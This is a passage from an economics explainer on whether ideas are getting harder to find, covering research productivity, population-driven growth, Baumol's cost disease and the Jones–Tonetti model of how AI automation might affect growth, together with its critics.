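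These are good reasons not to read a decade of low TFP growth as a decade without invention. But research productivity could have stayed constant only if the measurements understate growth enormously. Even if TFP grew only 1% a year in the 1930s, a 23-fold rise in research would then imply true growth of 23% a year in the 2000s.

Researchers are difficult to count as well. In a deliberately speculative exercise, Guzey and colleagues remove the 18-fold rise in chip research in four steps:

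1. They leave out work by chip companies that has nothing to do with semiconductors, which cuts the rise to eightfold. Bloom and colleagues had made this adjustment themselves as a check.
2. They assume that half of the remaining research went into other semiconductor products, such as sensors and solar cells, which leaves a fourfold rise.
3. They suppose that the best engineers moved to software and that those who stayed had a quarter as many ideas each, which removes the rest of the rise.
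4. They assume that ageing companies became twice as bad at using ideas, and the result is that ideas became easier to find.

Only the first step rests on data about chip research. Guzey and colleagues themselves think it extremely unlikely that the research needed for each doubling stayed constant. Their point about talent is fair, though. Bloom and colleagues assume that pay reflects ability, so that one brilliant engineer costs about as much as the two ordinary ones needed to replace them. But Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only about a fifth more than the average male graduate.

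What's New Under the Sun calculates how large the error would need to be for research productivity to have stayed constant. Semiconductor research has many aims besides fitting more transistors on a chip, but the share of work devoted to that aim would have had to fall from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015. For maize, the share devoted to raising yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95%. These shares probably fell somewhat, but a fall that large is unlikely.

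### Whether the trouble lies in markets

A technology raises output only after companies have developed it, sold it and persuaded people to use it, and growth may slow because one of these steps fails. A 2025 essay in the magazine *Asterisk* argues this, drawing on *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, a 2025 working paper by Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag, Jack Liang, Peter Schott and Nikolas Zolas.

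Fort and her co-authors linked patents to US census records of companies and compared each company's patent count with its R&D spending. The average company's ratio of patents to R&D was about 50% higher than in 1977, though the figures vary so much that there may have been no change. To check whether companies were just patenting smaller advances, the team also counted breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Companies produced about three times as many of these per dollar of R&D as in 1977.

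Yet the stock market's response to the average patent had weakened. According to Asterisk, this suggests that companies make better inventions than before but earn less from them. Other research supports the idea that competition has weakened. Ryan Decker and colleagues found that the average US company's productivity kept growing at its old rate while less productive companies gained market share. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates attribute most of the loss of dynamism to lagging companies failing to catch up with the leaders. No one has established why, but market power, regulation and poorly directed finance are possible causes.

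Patents measure ideas more directly than sales or TFP do, but they are also imperfect. American courts made software easier to patent in the 1980s and 1990s, so companies may now file more patents for the same amount of invention. A patent that moves the share price less may also contain a smaller advance. The breakthrough measure partly addresses that problem, but the text of a patent in a fashionable new field can resemble later patents simply because many companies moved into the field.

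The market explanation also fits chips poorly. Manufacturers put their own improvements straight into production, and the transistor count rises whether or not the chip sells well. The explanation is more plausible for the economy as a whole, where weaker competition could explain why TFP growth slowed by less than a factor of two. But weaker competition would have to be far more damaging to explain why 23 times as much research did not speed growth up, and the evidence for it begins only in the late 1970s. Weaker markets may still have caused some of the recent slowdown, even if research effort rose over the long run because research got harder.

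Bloom and colleagues raise two further possibilities. Established companies may spend more on R&D that protects their position, and governments may have cut back too far on basic research. In either case, better policy could restore some of the lost research productivity.

### Whether science has become less disruptive

A separate line of research looks for the decline in citations. In *Nature* in January 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They called a paper disruptive if later authors cite it without citing the work it built on, as if it had made that work obsolete. The score is

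$$CD = \frac{n_F - n_B}{n_F + n_B + n_R}$$

where $n_F$ is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, $n_B$ the number that cite both it and its references, and $n_R$ the number that cite only its references. If six later papers cite it alone, two cite both and two cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. Average scores five years after publication fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field of science, and by roughly 80% to 90% for patents between 1980 and 2010.

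Much of the reported decline in scores may come from gaps in the records. If a database lists no references for a paper, both $n_B$ and $n_R$ are zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such gaps are more common for old papers. In 2024, Vincent Holst and colleagues attributed the decline to these gaps, while Park and his co-authors replied that a decline remains after allowing for them. Alexander Petersen and colleagues pointed out that scores fall even if science has not changed, because authors now cite many more papers than they used to, which makes them more likely to cite both a paper and its sources.

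The average is therefore weak evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Park's team also reported that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed roughly constant while the total grew enormously. This resembles chips and crops, where much more research produced about the same rate of progress, but the result depends on the same disputed score.

### Why harder ideas need not bring stagnation

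Growth sped up over thousands of years because more people were looking for ideas and had better means of finding and sharing them. If ideas had become harder to find and nothing else had changed, growth would have been fastest in the Stone Age, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. In Jones's equation, growth can stay steady and exponential even if ideas get harder to find (a positive β), as long as research effort also grows exponentially. A slowdown therefore needs a further cause, such as slower growth in research or less effective institutions.

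The equation also shows why steady growth may not last. US research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, has grown 4.3% a year since the 1930s, while the population has grown only about 1.1% a year. Most of the increase came from devoting more resources per person to research, which cannot continue indefinitely because the share of workers doing research cannot exceed 100%. If research effort grew only as fast as the population, with λ at one and β at 3.4, steady TFP growth would be 1.1 ÷ 3.4, or about 0.3% a year.

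That limit could be a long way off. Research employs a small share of the workforce even in rich countries. American companies also use ideas from abroad, so the number of researchers worldwide matters more than the number in the United States, and China and India have many talented people who have never had the chance to do research. Falling birth rates eventually shrink the pool of potential researchers, but AI could expand research without more people.

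## Two centuries of growth near 2 per cent and the case that it is slowing

For most of history, new methods came from farmers, smiths and sailors instead of professional researchers, so the number of people looking for ideas was roughly the number of people. In 1993 the American economist Michael Kremer used this to explain why growth sped up over a million years. He assumed that each person has the same small chance of a useful idea and that everyone can copy it, which makes methods improve at a rate proportional to the population. Like Malthus, he also assumed that better methods lead to more people, not better-fed ones. If food per person doesn't grow, the equation for Malthus's argument gives a population growth rate of

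$$n = \frac{g_A}{1-\alpha} = \frac{cN}{1-\alpha}$$

where $g_A$ is again the rate at which methods improve, α how strongly the harvest responds to extra workers, N the population and c a constant. Population growth is then proportional to population, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In Kremer's figures, the 170 million people alive in the year 1 were increasing by less than 0.1% a year, and the 3 billion alive in 1960 by about 2%.

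The loop can keep speeding up even if ideas get harder to find. If α is 0.6, methods that are 1% better feed 2.5% more people, so growth accelerates as long as β, the exponent for how fast research gets harder, is below 2.5. The American data of Bloom and colleagues imply a β of about 3.4, which would have slowed growth. Either research got harder more slowly in the past, or something besides population, such as writing, cities and trade, also helped speed up growth.

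Kremer used the end of the last ice age as a natural experiment, because rising seas then cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island off from Eurasia and Africa. By 1500 their technology ranked in order of size. Eurasia had ocean-going ships, the Americas had farming and cities, mainland Australians had more kinds of tools than Tasmanians, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This fits the theory, but there were only five places, and Eurasia also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate.

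### Explosion, jumps or neither

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated the world's faster-than-exponential population growth and calculated that the population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 (Naudé, 2023, *Melancholy Hues*). The actual population on that date was about 8.3 billion.

David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made a more careful attempt in 2020. He fitted a growth equation with random shocks to estimates of world output going back 12,000 years, and his central estimate put the explosion in 2047. He took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly smooth growth suggest, but he didn't expect infinite output. Growth in recent decades has been slower than his equation predicts.

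The American economist Robin Hanson saw separate modes of growth instead of one accelerating curve. By his estimates, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 1,000 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. The two transitions sped growth up about 250-fold and 67-fold. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's method can't show that a third jump is coming, because two are too few to establish a pattern.

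The ancient data are too poor to settle whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps. Estimates of the world's population in the year 1 range from about 150 million to more than 300 million, and figures for earlier dates are mostly guesses. Output figures are worse. The economist Bradford DeLong, whose series many of these studies use, estimated early incomes partly from how fast the population was growing. If output and population speed up together in his series, that is partly because he assumed a link between them. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, reviewed this evidence in 2020 and concluded that it could not rule out a simpler history, in which growth was slow and uneven until a single large rise in the last few centuries.

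### How the loop broke and growth became steady

The loop depends on extra income leading to extra people, and in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries it stopped doing so. *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking* (Kenny, 2023) attributes this change to technology itself. Better food and medicine meant that more children survived, so parents needed fewer births to raise the family they wanted. Higher wages meant that parents gave up more income for the time they spent raising children. New machines and methods raised the value of schooling, which gave parents a reason to have fewer children and educate each for longer. World population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen to about 0.8%.

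Once incomes could rise, they rose at a surprisingly even pace in the leading economies. Britain's income per person grew closer to 1% than 2% a year in the early and middle nineteenth century. In the United States, growth has averaged close to 2% since about 1870, which doubles income every 35 years and raises it nearly twentyfold in 150. Electricity, the car, antibiotics and the computer did not change the long-run average much.

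The steady pace of past growth doesn't guarantee that it will continue at 2%. It depended on rising research effort, longer schooling and more women taking paid jobs, none of which can continue forever. Charles Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about 0.3 of the roughly 2 percentage points of yearly growth since the 1950s. Growth may also have been steady because slow-improving tasks held back the gains from fast-improving ones.

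### Gordon and Cowen on gains that come only once

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon argued that 1870 to 1970 was a special century because inventions such as electric light and power, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern drugs changed daily life in ways that could happen only once. Travel went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet, and has stayed there. Households no longer had to carry water and coal by hand. Gordon's estimates of US productivity growth fit this argument.

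| Period | TFP growth per year | Gordon's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% | The great inventions spread through factories and homes |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% | Most of their effects are complete |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% | Computers and the internet reorganise offices and shops |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% | That reorganisation is largely complete |

Gordon also expected ageing, stagnating education, inequality and public debt to slow growth in most people's incomes. According to Mokyr's *The Next Age of Invention* (2014), Gordon predicted in an earlier version of this forecast that disposable income for the bottom 99% of Americans would grow 0.2% a year, a tenth of the country's average growth rate in the twentieth century.

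In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), the economist Tyler Cowen compared the easy gains of the past to low-hanging fruit. America had plenty of free land, powerful new technologies to spread, and many bright children with little schooling. About 6% of young Americans finished high school in 1900 and about three-quarters did by 1970, a rise the country could not repeat because the share can't exceed 100%. Cowen expected new breakthroughs to end the stagnation eventually.

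The table is strong evidence that growth slowed after 1970, but much weaker evidence about the future, since nobody can list the inventions still to come. Growth from 1920 to 1970 was also exceptional. On Gordon's figures, output per person grew 1.84% a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.41% from 1920 to 1970 and 1.77% from 1970 to 2014. Growth after 1970 was therefore only slightly slower than before 1920, though much slower than in the fifty years between.

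### Mokyr's replies

In a VoxEU column, Joel Mokyr objects to the fruit metaphor because science also produces better instruments, which make new discoveries possible. Better microscope lenses in the 1820s opened the way to the germ theory of disease, and X-ray crystallography, developed in 1912, helped reveal the structure of DNA forty years later. Scientists now have gene sequencers, fast computers and databases they can search in seconds, so he expects discovery to speed up.

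This is a good explanation of why discoveries didn't run out long ago. But the researchers Bloom and colleagues studied had many of these tools, and their research productivity still fell. To stop that decline, better instruments would have to help more than they have in the past half-century, which is possible but needs separate evidence.

Mokyr's other reply is that national accounts miss much of what technology does. Aspirin, light bulbs and chlorinated water transformed lives but cost so little that they barely registered in measured output. The accounts also exclude the value of leisure, although people have more of it and better ways to enjoy it. He is right that measured output understates well-being. But unmeasured benefits can explain a slowdown only if they grew faster after 1970 or 2004 than before, and the uncounted gains of the earlier period, from clean water to antibiotics,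 were enormous. The economist Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that the American slowdown since 2004 had reduced annual output by nearly $3 trillion, far more than most estimates of what free digital services are worth to their users. The slowdown also occurred across rich countries, regardless of how much information technology they made or used.

### Productivity since 2019

The usual up-to-date figure is labour productivity, or output per hour of work. It measures technology less purely than TFP because it also rises when firms buy more equipment. US output per hour rose at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures are volatile, and the rise over the whole year was 2.1%. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. As a result,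 American workers now produce nearly 5% more per hour than they would have at the old rate.

In his 2016 book, Gordon forecast that US output per hour would grow 1.2% a year up to 2040. Growth has so far been almost twice that rate, but still well below the 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970.

Statisticians also keep revising these figures. In March 2026 the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% because people had worked fewer hours than it thought. RTTNews' later report *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) put third-quarter GDP growth at 4.3% instead of 3.4%, so the productivity figure for that quarter will probably go up too.

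Most of the evidence suggests that the pickup in productivity has causes other than AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a staff paper from the US Federal Reserve, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far. They think the pickup probably comes from causes older than the spread of generative AI, which most people first encountered when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Greek news site newmoney, relaying the New York Times, lists as causes low unemployment, which pushes employers to economise on labour, digital record-keeping and remote work.

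The yearly figures also don't show the rise that a growing AI effect would produce. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* gives revised growth of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, and growth in the latest year was 2.1%, even though far more firms were using AI by then. Three years are too few to rule out an effect, because a slowdown from other causes could be hiding it.

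The Federal Reserve's leaders disagree about how AI will affect growth. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, said in November 2026 that AI "could supercharge idea generation" and hold growth well above its long-run average. *Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) describes this view as more optimistic than that of many of his colleagues. The vice chair, Philip Jefferson, expects new technology to raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually", according to Stocktwits' *Fed Vice Chair Says AI’s Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation*. He says that, for now, spending on data centres is mainly raising demand and prices.

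Other rich economies have seen much less of a pickup. The European Central Bank calculated that output per hour rose 6.7% in the United States between late 2019 and mid-2024, but only 0.9% in the euro area. British output per hour has grown by around half a per cent a year since the 2008 financial crisis, down from roughly 2% before it. European firms can buy most of the same software, so a new technology alone is unlikely to explain the faster American growth.

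### What a shrinking population would do

Jones's equation links growth to the number of researchers, and his *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) considers what happens if that number falls permanently. He now sits on a Federal Reserve task force on productivity and works with the internal think tank of the AI company Anthropic, according to CNA's *Fed's Warsh to take stock of AI revolution*. Most growth models assume a constant or growing population, but women in many countries now have, on average, fewer than the roughly 2.1 children needed to replace each generation. If birth rates stay below that level worldwide, the population shrinks exponentially.

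Suppose research effort falls in step with population at a rate η, and technology starts out growing at $g_0$. Each generation of researchers is smaller than the last, so the total amount of research that people will ever do is finite. With λ at one, technology approaches a ceiling, which is its starting level multiplied by

$$\left(1+\frac{\beta g_0}{\eta}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If β is three and both rates are 1% a year, that is the cube root of 4, or about 1.59. The table compares this case with the earlier one, in which the research workforce merely stops growing.

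| Years | Fixed workforce: growth | Fixed workforce: level | Shrinking 1% a year: growth | Shrinking 1% a year: level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 50 | 0.4% | 1.36 | 0.28% | 1.30 |
| 100 | 0.25% | 1.59 | 0.13% | 1.43 |
| 300 | 0.1% | 2.15 | 0.01% | 1.57 |
| Eventually | Towards zero | No ceiling | Towards zero | 1.59 |

The two paths look much alike for a century. After that, one workforce keeps making slow progress while the shrinking one makes almost none, and by year 300 the shrinking population is a twentieth of its original size. Jones calls this outcome an "Empty Planet", in which living standards level off as humanity dwindles. If families instead have slightly more children than replacement requires, knowledge and incomes grow without limit in his model, so a small difference in family size has an enormous effect in the long run. He also finds that if a society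 waits too long to raise its birth rate, even the best policy may be unable to return it to growth.

The model leaves out some things that could make a shrinking world richer or poorer. Each person would have more land and minerals, but a smaller population might struggle to support highly specialised industries, and knowledge that nobody practises can be lost. Birth rates could also recover over such a long time.

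World population would eventually fall by 1% a year if women everywhere had about 1.5 children, but it is not expected to start falling for decades. The United Nations projected in 2024 that it would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and be only slightly lower in 2100. A group at the University of Washington expected an earlier, lower peak of 9.7 billion in 2064. But populations are already shrinking in China and Japan, which do a large share of the world's research, and much of the remaining growth will be in sub-Saharan Africa, which does little of it.

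Kenny reaches a milder conclusion from a similar loop. Education took over from population size as the main source of ideas, but he expects its returns to decline too, because researchers need longer to reach the frontier and have to work in larger teams. He adds that ageing societies take fewer risks and that people increasingly want better services, such as care and teaching, where productivity is hard to raise. He expects progress to slow considerably but not to stop as long as there are people, and he sees no cause for panic if ten billion people are living well while the frontier advances slowly.

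Kenny proposes letting more of the people already alive do research. In 2018 there were about 1,400 researchers per million people worldwide, compared with over 4,000 in high-income countries, so matching the rich-country rate everywhere would roughly triple the total. Rich countries waste talent too. Alex Bell and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the rate of white men from rich ones. Tripling the research workforce at the start of the decline in the table would raise the ceiling from 1.59 to 2.15. That gain is worth generations of progress, but technology would still level off.

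Technology can avoid a ceiling altogether only if research effort stops depending on the number of people. AI could make this possible if it can replace researchers, not just help them. Technology could then keep growing steadily even as the population shrank, as long as effective research effort kept rising fast enough. People would have to contribute a smaller and smaller share of the work, so continued growth would depend on whether any essential part of research still needed them.

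## How the hardest tasks limit growth from automation

Research, like many activities, combines work that machines can speed up with work that still takes a person's time. As the machines get faster, the human part accounts for more of the total cost, so each further improvement in the machines adds less to output. For this reason, many economists expect AI to raise growth only slowly.

### Baumol's cost disease

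In the 1960s the American economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied the finances of orchestras and theatres. A Schubert string quartet takes four players about as long to perform as it did in the 1820s. But their pay has to rise roughly in line with pay in factories, where output per hour has grown many times over, or musicians would take other jobs. Concerts therefore get steadily more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it affects teaching and nursing for the same reason.

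Tasks that are hard to automate can also slow the growth of a whole economy. Suppose an economy with a fixed workforce produces only bicycles and lessons, and people want one lesson for every bicycle. At first each takes a day's work, so half the workforce makes bicycles. Bicycle workshops then become 3% more productive every year, while teaching doesn't change. Total output grows about 1.5% a year at first. After 47 years a bicycle takes only a quarter of a day, so a lesson costs as much as four bicycles, and four-fifths of the workforce teaches. Output now grows about 0.6% a year, although the workshops are still improving by 3% a year. Even if bicycles took no work to make, each lesson would still take a day, so the economy could never produce more than twice what it did at the start.

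American farming employed about 40% of workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Farms became so productive that further improvements in farming hardly affect overall growth.

How severe the disease is depends on how easily lessons and bicycles can replace each other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above one, buyers switch to whatever gets cheaper, and the fast-improving part comes to make up most of the economy. If σ is below one, spending shifts towards whatever improves slowly, as in the example. Every task is then essential, and a slowly improving task is a weak link that limits total output however good the other tasks become. Michael Kremer published a related theory in 1993, named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

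Evidence from computers suggests that σ is below one. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Computing became cheaper faster than businesses found uses for it. These figures come from data published in 2024, before most of the recent boom in spending on data centres, so the share may be rising again.

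### What it would be worth to make some tasks free

Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti treat the economy as a large set of tasks. In its simplest form, their equation for output is

$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $Y_i$ is the amount of task i that people or machines do. When σ is below one, the exponent inside the bracket is negative. A task done in unlimited quantity therefore adds zero to the sum, not infinity, and the remaining tasks keep total output finite.

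This gives a simple formula for an extreme form of automation. If tasks that make up a share s of the economy become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Software is about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, the exponent is one, and 1/0.98 is about 1.02, so unlimited free software would make the country only 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI takes over all the work a person could do remotely at a computer. Labour earns about two-thirds of GDP, and they assume this work accounts for half of that, or a third of GDP. With their preferred σ of 0.3, the exponent is about 0.43 and the gain is about 19%, though the paper gives 18%.

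| Share made infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The table shows output as a multiple of its earlier level, which depends greatly on σ. The 19% figure also appears in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published a later essay by Jones, but there it is the gain from automating half of the economy's inputs, as the formula gives when σ is 0.2.

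Jones and Tonetti base their choice of σ on studies of how easily machines replace workers. In a 2022 review, Sebastian Gechert and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between the two at about 0.3, and some recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Firms can respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, which makes machines and workers look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are. The true σ should therefore be lower than these estimates. A value well below one is reasonable for the past economy, but nobody has measured σ for an economy in which AI does most office work.

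The formula also assumes that the replaced workers stay idle. In the example with a third of GDP, half the workforce, measured by pay, would be free to do something else. If all of them moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the labour in those tasks would double. The gain in the same model would then be about 48% instead of 19%, which is much larger but still far from explosive growth.

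Even automating 95% of the economy gives only a one-time gain if people still have to do the rest. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold, about as much as it would in 65 years of 2% growth. After that, output per person can grow only as fast as people improve at the remaining 5%. Jones and Tonetti put that rate at 0.5% a year, so their model reaches a plateau at a high level of income.

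### How much past growth came from automation

The model also gives a way to work out what automation has contributed so far. Jones and Tonetti divide TFP growth into two parts:

$$g_{TFP} = g_{base} + s_K\,(g_M - g_H)$$

Here $g_M$ is the rate at which machines improve at the tasks they do, $g_H$ is the rate at which people improve at theirs, and $s_K$ is the share of income that goes to machines and other capital. The baseline, $g_{base}$, is $g_H$ plus growth from anything else that raises productivity on all tasks, such as better management.

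A firm replaces a person with a machine when the machine can do the task at the same cost, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes in later years, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the person would have.

Jones and Tonetti took most of their numbers from government statistics, but nobody keeps a record of which tasks machines have taken over, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this. For each sector, they asked it to list at least a hundred essential tasks that people could in principle do, such as fitting a windscreen in a car factory, and to estimate how much of each task machines did at various dates. They then averaged the answers. Across American private business, the automated share rose from about 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

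When machines take over a task, the workers who did it can move to the remaining tasks, so output per worker rises even if nobody gets better at anything. With σ at 0.3, this effect explains slightly more than all of the 2.3% yearly growth in Jones and Tonetti's measure of labour productivity, leaving baseline growth of at most −0.1% a year. Machines must then have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Since capital earned 35% of income on average, that gap accounts for essentially all of the 1.2% yearly growth in TFP.

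These figures are limits because Jones and Tonetti don't know exactly which tasks firms automated. They assume that firms tended to start with the tasks that used the most labour. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as inverting a matrix, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87% of the TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. The machines would have become so good at their old tasks that almost nobody would have spent money on them, and capital's share of income would have fallen to nearly zero instead of reaching 42%. With σ at 0.1, 57% of the growth would have disappeared.

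The 87% figure is uncertain because it depends on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the machines' lead over people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case, but the minimum loss implied by their method would be close to zero. With σ at 0.5, the loss is 134%, meaning productivity would have fallen without new automation even as machines improved. The estimate has also changed between versions. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at around half. Jones and Tonetti label the paper preliminary and plan to repeat the ChatGPT exercise many times to find its margin of error.

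The broader conclusion that growth needed machines to spread to new tasks has better support. It follows from any σ well below one, and it is consistent with the shrinking shares of farming and computers.

### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop to their model. The economy spends part of its output on research, and the resulting ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, which raises output and research funding. Ideas also get harder to find in the model, and the exponent β, which determines how fast this happens, is set at three.

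In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of automation in American business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under steady growth. In the other, every sector behaves like the computer industry, where machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and reaches nearly 10% by 2040.

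Newer runs of the simulations give somewhat faster growth. In a May talk at Stanford, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) shows growth of 2.6% instead of 2.5% in the slow simulation and 13% instead of nearly 10% in the fast one.

The fast simulation illustrates what would happen if machines everywhere improved as computers have. Its dates are already too early, since it begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the American economy's actual rate since then.

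Each simulation has three versions, which differ only in what happens to the last few tasks. In one, machines can eventually do every task. In another, people always have to do 3% of tasks. In the intermediate version, the human share keeps shrinking towards zero but never reaches it.

In the slow simulation, these three paths look the same for about 75 years, so no one living through that period could tell from the growth figures which path the economy was on. Machines already do 81% of tasks, and whether they can do the last 3% makes no difference while people still do 19%. At the past rate of automation, the human share would take more than a century to fall from 19% to 3%. The loop shortens that time, but for decades machines take over much the same tasks on all three paths.

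After that, growth depends on whether machines can do every task. If they can, growth explodes, because output then depends only on machines, and the economy can build more of them. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year. In the fast simulation, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people, because the model has no other limit on growth.

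In the middle version of the slow simulation, growth climbs towards 19% a year. That figure comes from the equation

$$g = \frac{\Phi\, n}{1-\Phi}$$

where n is population growth and Φ measures the strength of the loop. Jones and Tonetti set n at 1%, and their estimates for American business make Φ 0.95. If Φ were 0.9, growth would approach 9% instead, and if it reached one, growth would explode. A small error in Φ therefore changes the distant future completely while hardly affecting the next few decades. The assumption about population matters as much, because if population stopped growing, the same equation would give long-run growth of zero.

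### Whether AI could remove the weak links sooner

The objections are mostly about timing, since Jones and Tonetti agree that growth could explode once machines can do everything. Responding in March to an earlier version of their paper, Coey (2026) pointed out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that little in the model is specific to AI. A growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years earlier.

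Coey first objects that a new idea in the model improves machines by the same percentage at every task. In reality, the tasks that hold everything else back become expensive, so inventors gain most from automating them. Julian Simon described this response to scarcity for metals, and there is no obvious reason why it shouldn't work for tasks. But teaching, health care and building have been getting relatively more expensive for decades, so inventors already had this incentive, and output per worker in American construction has still fallen since about 1970. Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation uses the past rate of automation, which already reflects whatever research high prices have prompted. For the objection to succeed, AI would have to make research on the hardest tasks more productive than it used to be.

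AI systems may become digital workers, whose numbers can grow with investment instead of the birth rate. Coey suggests adding them to the model as a third way of doing each task, alongside people and machines. Digital workers would remove the main drag on growth if they could do the tasks that now need people. If they could only do office work such as writing software, they would be another kind of machine, and people would still limit output in the other tasks. The model can already represent AI that takes over office work, so adding digital workers changes the forecast only if they also spread faster or to harder tasks.

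A more serious gap is that the model has no separate feedback loop for AI. In the model, an idea for building better AI has the same effect as an idea about engines, raising output a little and so providing slightly more money for research of every kind. The model therefore can't show what would happen if AI systems improved their own successors directly, years before the wider economy felt much effect. Such a loop would speed up only if AI added research effort faster than research got harder. AI might also change how research works, for example by helping scientists combine earlier results, but Coey admits the evidence is still anecdotal.

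Coey also questions the assumption that either a person or a machine does each task. Many people work together with AI, so better AI could make them more productive at the tasks that hold growth back. This matters because Jones and Tonetti assumed that people improve by 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection, guided by the low baseline they had calculated. If AI tools let a nurse or an electrician improve 2% a year instead, growth could continue at 2% even if some tasks always needed people.

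Peter McCluskey, who blogs at Bayesian Investor, accepts most of the model but expects automation much sooner. Jones and Tonetti list tasks they think people will still do for at least several decades, including running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 machines will be better than people at any of these tasks that growth requires. He expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by around the end of the decade, and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. In his view, the value of σ stops mattering at that point because the remaining weak links will be things like energy, not human labour.

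He is right that σ matters less as machines take over the last human tasks, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 would miss most of the effect of recent AI. His case for the date is weaker. It relies on METR's time horizons and similar benchmarks, which mostly measure work on a computer, and he asserts that the trend carries over to physical tasks. Jones's counterexample is the slow progress of self-driving cars in the more than twenty years since driverless vehicles completed a 2005 desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Factories would also have to build capable robots by the hundreds of millions, which takes longer than copying software.

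*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival model in which growth explodes if technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output reaches infinity within six years. Weak links don't prevent explosive growth if machines take over further tasks quickly enough.

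Davidson and colleagues agree with Jones and Tonetti that the outcome depends on the pace of automation, but they estimate that pace from recent AI instead of from seventy years of American business. Recent AI is the better guide to what software can do, but not to how quickly a whole economy reorganises, for which the longer record is more useful. A six-year explosion would require farms, hospitals and building sites to change far faster than they ever have.

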